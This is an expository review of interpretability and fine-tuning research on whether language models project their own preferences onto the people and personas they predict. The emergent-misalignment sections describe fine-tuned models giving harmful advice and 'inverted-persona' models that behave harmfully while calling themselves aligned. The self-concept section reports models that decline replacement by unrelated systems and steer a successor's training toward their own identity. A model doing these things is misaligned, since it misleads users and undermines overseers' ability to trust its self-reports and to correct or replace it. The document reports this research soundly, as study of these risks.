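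Forecasting didn't make Gemini more accurate, though. It was wrong on 45.6% of replies in role-play and 46.8% as an observer. The observers' shared tendency to predict that replies would fail may also be less of a mistake than it looks. The researchers chose the replies so that exactly half had changed someone's mind, but most replies on the forum presumably don't, and a forecaster who knew that would be right to expect failure.

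## Whether a model represents its own and others' preferences in the same way

The experiments on role-play and forecasting compare models' answers, but researchers can also examine the activations that produce them. If a model projects, whatever encodes the Assistant's preference in its activations should also affect how it predicts someone else's preference. To test this, researchers need to be able to read a preference from activations and change it.

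### From choices to a preference vector

Gilg and colleagues built both tools for two post-trained models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They used each model's pairwise choices to fit a utility score for every task.

They then gave the model each task on its own and recorded its activations, $x$, at the token that closes the user's message. In Gemma, each layer's activations at one token are 5,376 numbers. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates some property from these numbers, in this case the task's utility:

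$$\hat{\mu}=w^{\top}x+b$$

The formula multiplies each activation by a weight, sums the results, and adds a constant $b$. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced the utilities of 4,000 tasks. The list of weights, $w$, is the preference vector. It defines a direction in the space of possible activations, and tasks whose activations lie further along it get higher scores.

*Steering* uses the same vector to change the activations. While the model read a pair of tasks, the researchers added the vector to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from those for the other's. At layer 23 of Gemma, with the vector scaled to 6% of the activations' typical size, the model chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. When they swapped the addition and subtraction, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

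| | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of probe with utilities, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| The same, for topics left out of training | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Change in the chance of choosing a task when steering is reversed | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The vector therefore predicts Qwen's choices very well, but steering with it barely changes them. The Qwen figure comes from a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks, and other ways of steering might work better on a model of its type. In Gemma, the vector can change choices but doesn't seem to be necessary for them. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98% to 99% of the choices stayed the same.

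A probe can also predict preferences by detecting something that correlates with them. If a model likes fiction, a probe that only detects fiction will predict its preferences well. Gilg and colleagues therefore changed what the model liked while keeping the tasks the same. Adding "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" to the prompt changed the probe's scores for tasks about cheese, and these changes correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. They also compared ten-sentence biographies that differed only in one sentence, which gave the character either a liking or a dislike for some subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the edit raised the score of the matching task more than that of any other task in a set of 50.

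### Reading an evil persona with the Assistant's probe

The hardest test used an evil persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. His preferences had a weak negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.146).

If the Assistant's probe always tracked the Assistant's own preferences, its correlation with Kross's utilities would also be near −0.146. The correlation was instead positive, at 0.243, although the probe's training data contained none of Kross's choices. This correlation is weak and accounts for about 6% of the variation in his utilities.

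The result also holds for personas other than Kross. The researchers trained a probe on each of seven personas, including a mathematician and a slacker, and applied every probe to the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe predicted the new persona's preferences better than the overlap between the two personas' preferences could explain.

They also wrote replies to 500 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless on the same topic, and used the probe to score Gemma's activations as if Gemma had just given each reply. The harmless replies scored 4.52 points higher on average under the Assistant, but the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher under Kross. A probe built on a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a conversation is about, still scored the harmless replies higher under Kross, so the conversation's subject doesn't easily explain the reversal. In Qwen, and in Gemma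 when it had read only the request, the difference shrank under Kross but didn't reverse.

Steering carried over much more strongly than prediction. Reversing the direction of steering with the Assistant's vector moved the average chance that the six other personas chose the steered task from about 5% to 95%. Steering could even make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, contrary to his instructions. If the vector only made Gemma follow its persona prompt more closely, steering should have pushed Kross toward the harmful task every time.

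In open conversation, the vector raised a judge model's rating of how evil Kross was from 3.1 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale. This suggests that the direction in Gemma encodes something like "what the current character favours".

### Shared machinery and shared contents

A model can represent everyone's preferences in the same way without bias, just as a bank adviser can use the same form to record every client's risk tolerance. The adviser makes a mistake if he enters his own figure, or an average of his own and the client's, instead of the client's. The experiments with Kross are evidence that Gemma uses the same representation for different characters' preferences. Whether this leads to egocentric bias depends on whether Gemma's own preferences affect the values it represents for others.

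Suppose a model uses the same vector to encode how much the Assistant likes the volatile fund and how much the Assistant's clients like it, on a scale from −1 to 1. The Assistant dislikes the fund, so its own value is −1. The table shows what the vector would encode while the model predicts the preferences of three clients.

| Client's liking for the fund | Shared vector, client's preference only | Shared vector, Assistant's preference weighted 0.2 | Vector reserved for the Assistant |
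|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the middle pattern shows both shared machinery and projection, because part of the Assistant's preference remains in the client's score. A model with a reserved vector could still predict clients' preferences correctly using another part of the network. The cautious client's score is −1 in every column, so a researcher can't use clients who agree with the Assistant to tell the patterns apart.

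To show bias, a researcher would need to find this residue in the model's errors about people whose preferences she knows. Kross is unsuitable because he is fictional, so nobody can say how much he would really dislike summarising a news article. His measured utilities come only from the choices Gemma made in his role. If the Assistant's kindness had affected those choices, it would also have affected the standard for judging the probe's scores.

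Gilg and colleagues did find a different kind of bias, in their own probes. Leaving out the Assistant, they applied each persona's probe to the other personas and statistically removed whatever the target persona's own preferences could explain. The scores still correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on. For example, a probe trained on the mathematician probably learns partly to detect proofs, so it keeps giving proofs high scores when Gemma plays the slacker. Gemma doesn't use the probe to make its choices, so these scores don't show that the slacker likes proofs.

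The same analysis offers some evidence against the idea that the Assistant's preferences underlie every persona's. After removing the preferences of both the training persona and the target, the researchers checked which other personas' preferences the scores still resembled. The Assistant came second, behind the mathematician and about level with two others. If its preferences underlay every persona's, it should have ranked clearly first.

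All of these results concern characters created by a prompt. When Gilg and colleagues instead trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe with the Assistant's at 0.05, so the two no longer seemed to share a representation of preferences. But probes did carry over to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Perhaps small models have to reuse their preference representations, while large ones can keep them separate. If so, Gemma would be a poor guide to the largest commercial models.

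### Separate readings for two points of view

For beliefs, researchers have found that a model can represent two points of view at once. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct the story of Noor and the swapped milk, followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". If Noor doesn't see the swap, the statement is true but she doesn't believe it. They trained one set of probes to detect whether a reader who knows the whole story would believe the statement, and another to detect whether Noor would.

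They placed a probe on each *attention head*, a component that moves information between positions in the text. The probes could detect the reader's view in many heads. They found no sign of Noor's view in most heads, but detected it with over 80% accuracy in a group in the middle layers. In some heads, the probes could detect both views and whether they agreed.

Mistral tended to answer as if Noor knew what the reader knew, and got 33% of the false-belief questions right. Zhu and colleagues then pushed its activations in the direction that represented "true for Noor, false for the reader". Accuracy on the false-belief questions rose to 66%, while accuracy on stories in which Noor sees the swap fell from 95% to 85%. Pushing the activations in a random direction had almost no effect.

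The push may have worked partly by making Mistral contradict the facts of the story. In a harder task, where the model had to infer a belief from an action, accuracy rose by 22 points on false-belief stories but fell by 30 points on the other stories. In the simpler task, though, the gain was much larger than the loss, which suggests that the model was using a representation of the disagreement.

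The study calls the reader's view "self", but this view covers only what the model can work out from the story, not what the Assistant likes. The results also come from small models, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which belief representations improved with model size and instruction tuning. In that work, representations of other people's beliefs also changed with irrelevant prompt details, while those of the all-knowing view were fairly stable. Aoki and Kawahara tested whether larger models reach such beliefs by simulation and found only small effects.

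Separate readings for beliefs are compatible with a shared vector for preferences, because the tasks differ. Following Noor's story requires tracking two views at once, whereas Gemma plays one character at a time, either the Assistant or Kross. A network could use one representation for whichever character is active and still need a second when it has to track two people at once.

### What stays the same when the persona changes

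A persona seems to change what a model favours more than what it treats as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They used a probe, which separates true statements from false ones, on false claims the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether.

A prompt made Llama identify itself as the character every time, but it had little effect on the model's internal representation of truth. Even after the researchers trained Llama on 300 answers given in character, the claims moved only 5% of the way from typical false statements to typical true ones. The persona still had some effect, because falsehoods the character would have accepted scored higher than similar falsehoods he would have rejected.

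Gilg and colleagues' preference vector gives true statements higher scores than false ones when Gemma plays the Assistant, but telling Gemma that it is a compulsive liar reverses this. This result is compatible with the previous finding if the vector measures what the character favours, since a liar can favour a statement that the model represents as false. The studies used different models and probes, so the comparison is loose. But if models predict users in the way they play characters, their factual beliefs may be more likely than their tastes to carry over into those predictions.

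*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, emphasises the differences between personas more. It concerns *trait vectors*, directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as assertiveness. Researchers usually extract these from a model in its default role. Extracting them under other personas gave different representations of the same trait, and the differences were consistent across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how steering changed behaviour and in how well probes worked.

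This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of a shared preference vector. The Assistant's probe correlates at 0.87 with the Assistant's own preferences but at only 0.24 with Kross's, so it also works much worse outside the default role. Gilg and colleagues looked for any overlap beyond what similar preferences would produce, and some overlap can exist alongside large differences.

Preferences may be easier to compare across personas than traits are. An assertive barrister and an assertive nurse behave differently, and a vector extracted from their behaviour may include that difference. A utility score, by contrast, measures how readily a persona chooses a task, whichever persona it is.

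### Predicting a user without becoming her

A model can predict what a user wants without playing the user. It keeps speaking as the Assistant, with the Assistant's own preferences, while it works out the user's. The experiments with Kross replaced one character with another, so they can't show what happens when a model has to represent two sets of preferences at once.

*The Geometry of Self-Other Distinction in Language Models*, a preliminary study on the forum LessWrong, compares a vector for the model having a trait with a vector for the user having the same trait. The two vectors were often nearly orthogonal, so moving along one hardly changes the position along the other. The study didn't yet have quantitative measures for evaluating its results.

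If the finding holds, it suggests that models encode "I am cautious" and "the user is cautious" differently, which would help keep the Assistant's caution out of a prediction. But nearly perpendicular vectors don't show that a model uses separate mechanisms for the two. Gilg and colleagues trained preference vectors on different personas, and these were also nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.09 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Each vector still predicted other personas' choices.

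Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* that models' ability to reason about minds can be separated from their tendency to attribute a mind to themselves. However, a model could deny having a mind while its measurable preferences still influence what it predicts about a user.

Other researchers have looked for people's preferences in a model's activations. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a linear probe applied while a model reads two replies to the same request but isn't asked about them. The probe identified the reply a person had preferred in about 61% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It might have detected something about what people like, or the model's own preference, which often agrees with people's. Testing pairs on which the model and the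 person disagree would help separate these explanations.

*UPSHIFT* (2026) constructs a preference direction for each user from how she intervenes in the assistant's replies. Adding this direction to the model's activations steers later replies toward what she seems to want. But the researchers supply the direction, so the method doesn't show how the model would have represented her preferences on its own.

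To test this directly, a researcher could combine these methods. She would train a probe on the Assistant's own choices between investments, then describe clients whose preferences she knows and ask in the third person which fund each would choose. If the probe's scores for the funds matched the clients' preferences, the model would probably be using the same representation for their preferences and its own. She could then steer the model along the probe's vector and see whether its predictions changed.

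Changing the client's score by pushing along the vector still wouldn't demonstrate egocentric bias, because the push would change the score even if the Assistant's caution hadn't already affected it. Removing the vector wouldn't settle the question either, since the Assistant's own choices hardly changed when Gilg and colleagues removed it from Gemma.

The researcher would have to change the Assistant's taste while keeping the description of the client the same. The simplest way would be to tell the Assistant in the prompt that it loves volatile investments. If it then predicted that the same client would prefer riskier investments, that would suggest projection, although the model might also treat the statement as a hint about the client. Changing the Assistant's taste through training would keep that hint out of the prompt.

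## Whether changing a model's dispositions changes its predictions of people unlike it

Retraining a model is the strongest test of projection because it changes the model's preferences without changing the people it predicts. It also avoids the main weakness of comparing different models, because two copies of one model start with the same beliefs about people.

Suppose an Assistant picks the 12% fund 20% of the time, and researchers train it until it picks the fund 80% of the time. Before and after the training, they ask it what percentage of retired savers and of young start-up employees would pick the fund. On the figures used earlier, the true shares are 26% and 56%. The table shows the answers to expect from three kinds of model: one that simulates savers and gives its own choice a weight of 0.2, one with an accurate theory of savers, and one with a stereotype that doubles the difference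 between the groups.

| | Retired, before | Retired, after | Start-up, before | Start-up, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 25 | 37 | 49 | 61 |
| Theory | 26 | 26 | 56 | 56 |
| Stereotype | 11 | 11 | 71 | 71 |

Only the simulated predictions change. After the training, they rise by 12 points for both groups, which makes them 11 points too high for retired savers and 5 points too high for start-up employees. Retired savers are less like the retrained Assistant, so researchers who tested only people similar to it could easily miss the problem.

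Real results would be harder to interpret than this table. A model that fully replaced its own taste with the client's would still be simulating, but its predictions wouldn't shift unless the training also changed how it turns tastes into choices. Training can also change a model's theory or stereotype of other people. After training on thousands of examples in which the Assistant buys volatile funds, a model may predict that savers in general buy them.

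### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can change its dispositions very broadly, making it behave badly on unrelated subjects. This is called *emergent misalignment*. Researchers first saw it after *fine-tuning* GPT-4o (training it further on a small dataset) on code with deliberate security flaws. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on the incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

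"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" identifies a direction in GPT-4o's activations that it calls a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. For a model trained on insecure code, further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

### One hundred personas after harmful training

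If a model bases the characters it plays partly on the Assistant, harmful training that changes the Assistant should also change those characters. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned one copy each of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B on insecure code and, as a control, another copy of each on secure code.

Each model then played 100 personas, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. As each persona, the model rated 30 items from a moral questionnaire from 0 to 5, ten times each. One item was "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." Costa and Vicente also had GPT-4o answer a personality questionnaire as the same personas. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

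| | Before | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score without a persona (0–100) | 93 | 96 | 68 |
| Moral ratings at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality ratings at either end of the scale | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Cases, out of 3,000, in which a persona's repeated moral ratings of one item differed by at least 4 points | 0 | 2 | 109 |

Costa and Vicente measured how far apart the personas were by taking each persona's average rating of an item and calculating the standard deviation across personas. After training on insecure code, this standard deviation rose by an average of 70% across the four models, with increases from 37% to 112%.

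Simple projection predicts something else. Suppose four personas rate an item 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the retrained Assistant would rate it 5.

| | Ratings | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.1 |
| Each persona moves halfway to the Assistant's answer | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Each persona moves to the nearer end of the scale | 0, 0, 5, 5 | 2.5 |

After the retraining, the differences between the personas grew, and their ratings clustered at the ends of the scale. A character who might once have slightly agreed with a statement now tended to agree or disagree strongly. If the personas had moved toward the retrained Assistant, the differences between them should have shrunk. The differences would have stayed the same if a fixed share of each persona's answers had always come from the Assistant's, as in the example of the two funds, because all the ratings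 would have shifted together.

The differences could also have grown if the Assistant's answers influenced the personas' answers before the training but not afterwards. But a 70% increase would require the Assistant's answers to have had a weight of about 0.4 in the personas' answers beforehand, and it is hard to see why harmful training would remove that influence.

Costa and Vicente call their explanation *persona-model collapse*, meaning damage to whatever a model uses to tell characters apart and keep them consistent. To look for signs of this inside Qwen3, they recorded its activations for 1,000 personas. After training on insecure code, activations in the last layer varied along about 10% fewer effective directions, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the control. Most other layers showed little difference, and Costa and Vicente trained only one copy of the model on each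 dataset.

Training on insecure code doesn't seem to have made the models less capable in general. None of the four showed a detectable loss on 228 general-knowledge questions, although GPT-4o and Qwen3 scored about 2 points lower. GPT-4o also still looked up numbers in a table without a mistake, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer with the right digit.

Costa and Vicente found that a persona's consistency in answering the same question fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, the control. Much of the instability therefore comes from fine-tuning itself. When a persona's repeated ratings differed, they usually differed by one point after secure code but often by two or more after insecure code. More than half of GPT-4o's increase in extreme moral ratings also appeared in the control, but the control had no such increase on the personality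 questionnaire.

Other harmful datasets had weaker effects. When Costa and Vicente trained two Qwen models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, the differences between personas grew by only 4% to 16%, and several of these increases could have been due to chance. They used gentler training settings, which may partly explain the weaker effects.

Costa and Vicente excluded one model whose results look more like convergence. After training on insecure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 75% of items the top rating, up from 32%. But it also answered most ordinary questions with code, and the copy trained on secure code did much the same, so they attributed the result to general damage.

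The personas are invented, so nobody can say which ratings would have been correct. The study also used only role-play, so it does not show whether forecasts about real people would become coarser too.

A more direct test of projection would be whether each persona's ratings moved toward the retrained Assistant's own. Without a persona, most of the models trained on insecure code rated nearly all moral concerns highly, including care and fairness. The original models rated care and fairness low when they played villains, such as a vengeful prison guard. The retrained Assistant behaved worse but didn't answer the questionnaire like a villain, so it isn't obvious whether projection should have moved the personas toward its questionnaire answers or toward answers that matched its behavior.

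### Models that behave badly and describe themselves as good

A model's description of itself can differ from what it does. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on different kinds of harmful data. They asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, and counted how many questions got at least one harmful answer. They also showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

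The copies trained on risky financial, medical and extreme-sports advice gave harmful answers to 87% to 93% of the questions, and almost always chose the misaligned description. The copies trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, but chose the aligned description every time. Weckauff and colleagues call these last three *inverted-persona* models. On a separate set of questions about themselves, these models rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself, so the inversion was incomplete.

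The researchers also showed each copy its own earlier answer beside an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The copy trained on insecure code picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was fairly harmless, but only 14% when it was very harmful. The copy trained on financial advice picked its own very harmful answers 99% of the time.

This is relevant to the simulation account because the models were predicting themselves. A model that ran its own decision process should have identified the answers it tends to give, however it describes its character. The insecure-code copy seems to have relied on its flattering self-description instead. Alternatively, it may have picked whichever answer looked more respectable, which would produce the same pattern if the alternatives usually differed from its own answers in how harmful they were.

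Suppose training makes an Assistant choose the 12% fund while it still describes itself as cautious. If it predicts savers' choices by running its own decision process, it should now predict bolder choices. If it reasons that it is cautious and most people are probably like it, its predictions should stay the same. Researchers therefore need to measure both the model's choices and its self-description, or they could look for a shift in the wrong direction. This also complicates Costa and Vicente's results, because insecure code was one of the datasets that separated choices from self-description, although in a different model.

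### Changing what a model takes itself to be

Training can also start by changing how a model describes itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models to give different answers to the question of what "I" refers to. One version of each model learned to say that it was its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), another that it was its stable preferences, another that it was the process currently running, and so on. They removed any training example that expressed a desire, an intention or a value judgment.

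They then described another deployment (another running copy of an AI system) and asked whether it was the model itself. They also asked whether the model would approve a plan to shut it down and give its work to an identical deployment or to an unrelated one. The table gives averages across the five models, in per cent.

| | Says an identical deployment is itself | Approves an identical replacement | Approves an unrelated replacement |
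|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | under 1 | 47 | 58 |
| "I am my weights" | 70 | 74 | 18 |
| "I am my preferences" | 83 | 84 | 13 |
| "I am this running process" | 0 | 11 | 5 |

Statements about identity alone changed the models' choices. A model that identified itself as its weights became much more likely to accept replacement by a system with the same weights, and much less likely to accept replacement by an unrelated one. The figures for the original models are less reliable, because one of them, gpt-oss-120b, reached a decision about replacement in only 20 of 64 attempts.

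In 67% to 88% of cases where the models could adjust a successor's training data, they also increased the share of examples that taught their own self-conception. They were deciding what the successor should be like, which resembles projection, but a model could make that decision while correctly predicting what the successor would otherwise have believed.

Hao and Ho measured the models' identity judgments and approvals, but didn't ask them to predict what another deployment would prefer, which would be a useful addition to the experiment. If a model gives its own preferences more weight when it predicts systems it regards as similar, training that widens its idea of itself should make it project its preferences more onto copies of itself. It's unclear whether it would also project them more onto human users, since none of the self-conceptions included them.

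### Reading the values of another instance

Projection should help a model predict a copy of itself, because its own preferences are about the best evidence available. *How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations*, a 2026 workshop study at the machine-learning conference ICLR, comes close to testing this. One instance of a model wrote a text expressing a particular value in a certain kind of relationship, such as one based on sharing, authority or market exchange. Another instance of the same model had to identify the value.

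Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models generally identified the values well. They did worst on self-enhancement (roughly, the pursuit of one's own success or power), especially in relationships based on sharing. One possible reason is that the models treated people who share as unselfish, which would be an error of theory.

High accuracy here is only weak evidence for projection. The first instance expressed a value it had been given, so the reader could not find the answer by consulting its own values. The reader might have drawn on how it would write about that value itself, but it could also have used ordinary knowledge of what words like "status" and "loyalty" suggest. To separate these explanations, researchers could have Gemini and GPT each read texts by both models. If each reader did better with its own model's texts, similarity would be helping.

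### Training a model to treat others like itself

Some safety researchers make a model's representations of itself and others more alike. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took the idea from research on empathy and used it to reduce deception.

In the main test scenario, a model and a burglar called Bob are in a house with a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another. Both have the goal of stealing the expensive one. When Bob asks where it is, the model can deceive him by pointing to the wrong room.

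For the training, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. They then adjusted the model to reduce

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{self}}-a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

where $a_i^{\text{self}}$ and $a_i^{\text{other}}$ are the activations at one layer for the two prompts. The table shows how often each model deceived Bob, and how often it was right in a further test in which it and Bob had seen an object in different places and it had to say where Bob thought the object was.

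| | Deception before | Deception after | Bob's belief, before | Bob's belief, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% | 100% | 95.2% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. The training carried over to some new stories, but Mistral still deceived Bob nearly every time in one about a treasure hunt.

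The training could blur distinctions a model needs. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and take the results on Bob's beliefs as evidence that the models could still distinguish themselves from him. But that test only covers beliefs. In the main story, Bob has exactly the same preferences as the model, so treating him like itself gives the right answer.

A test of preferences would use a model and a person who prefer different things. Suppose the model prefers an expensive painting, while Bob prefers a cheap vase because it belonged to his grandmother, and Bob asks the model which room to go to. If the training had taught the model to project its own preferences onto others, it would send him to the room with the painting.

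The researchers suggest that future training could increase the overlap between a model's representations of its own preferences and the user's, while preserving its performance. This would need great care, because the formula measures only the gap between the two. Suppose a model's liking for risk is 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and it correctly represents its user's as 8. Training could close the gap by raising the model's own liking to 8, lowering its estimate of the user's to 2, or moving both to 5. All three would bring the formula's result to zero, but the last two would make the model wrong about what its user wants. Researchers would have to check the model's predictions against users' actual choices to know which had happened.

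### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have retrained a model's preference and then tested its third-person predictions of real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) has some elements of such an experiment, because it fine-tuned models on people's preferences and worked with both real and simulated users. It found that people consistently preferred the fine-tuned models, but this doesn't show whether those models predict people's choices differently.

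It does show that the missing experiment would face a difficulty, because training aimed at one thing also changed others. The fine-tuned models wrote longer replies and became more sycophantic. A more sycophantic model might predict whatever seemed likely to please the questioner.

The experiment could start with retired savers and start-up employees who have already chosen between real funds. Researchers would make three copies of one model and train the first to choose bold investments for itself, the second to choose cautious ones, and the third on similar questions unrelated to risk. The training examples would show only the Assistant's own choices, with no information about savers. Each copy would then predict, in the third person, what these savers had chosen.

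The difference between the bold and the cautious copy estimates how much weight the model gives its own preference:

$$\lambda=\frac{p_{\text{bold}}-p_{\text{cautious}}}{s_{\text{bold}}-s_{\text{cautious}}}$$

Here $p$ is a copy's prediction and $s$ is how often it picks the risky fund itself. For the retired savers at the start of this section, $\lambda$ = (37 − 25)/(80 − 20) = 0.2. The researchers chose the copies' tastes, so the justified weight is zero and any projection of the new taste is egocentric bias.

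Before looking at the predictions, the researchers would need to check that the training had worked. They could test each copy on new investments, ask it to describe its attitude to risk, and check whether volatile funds score higher on the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found. They could also train further copies only to describe themselves as bold, much as Hao and Ho did with identity, to learn whether predictions follow a model's choices or its self-description.

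The largest remaining problem is that training may change the model's beliefs about savers. Asking it how many savers like risk wouldn't help, since its answer would also be a prediction and could reflect projection. The researchers could instead vary how much they tell the model about each person. If a saver has explained that she wants the highest return and doesn't mind large losses, the model would have little need to rely on general beliefs about savers. If the cautious copy still predicted the safe fund for her more often than the bold copy did, a change in those beliefs would be a poor explanation.

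The copies might also have learned to name one kind of fund whatever the question. The researchers could test for this by asking which fund a saver would *reject*. A copy that had only learned to say "the volatile fund" would still give that answer, whereas one that projected its own boldness onto the saver would name the safe fund.

Another option is to change the model's taste for risk without showing it any investments. Researchers have given models a love of cats by training them on apparently meaningless number sequences from a model that already loved cats. Sequences from a risk-loving model might pass on its taste for risk, but they could also pass on its beliefs about people.

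Finally, the researchers could reverse the training, as Wang and colleagues did with a few hundred harmless examples. If the bold copy's predictions returned to their old level once it was cautious again, general damage from fine-tuning would be an unlikely cause of the shift, because more fine-tuning shouldn't repair such damage.
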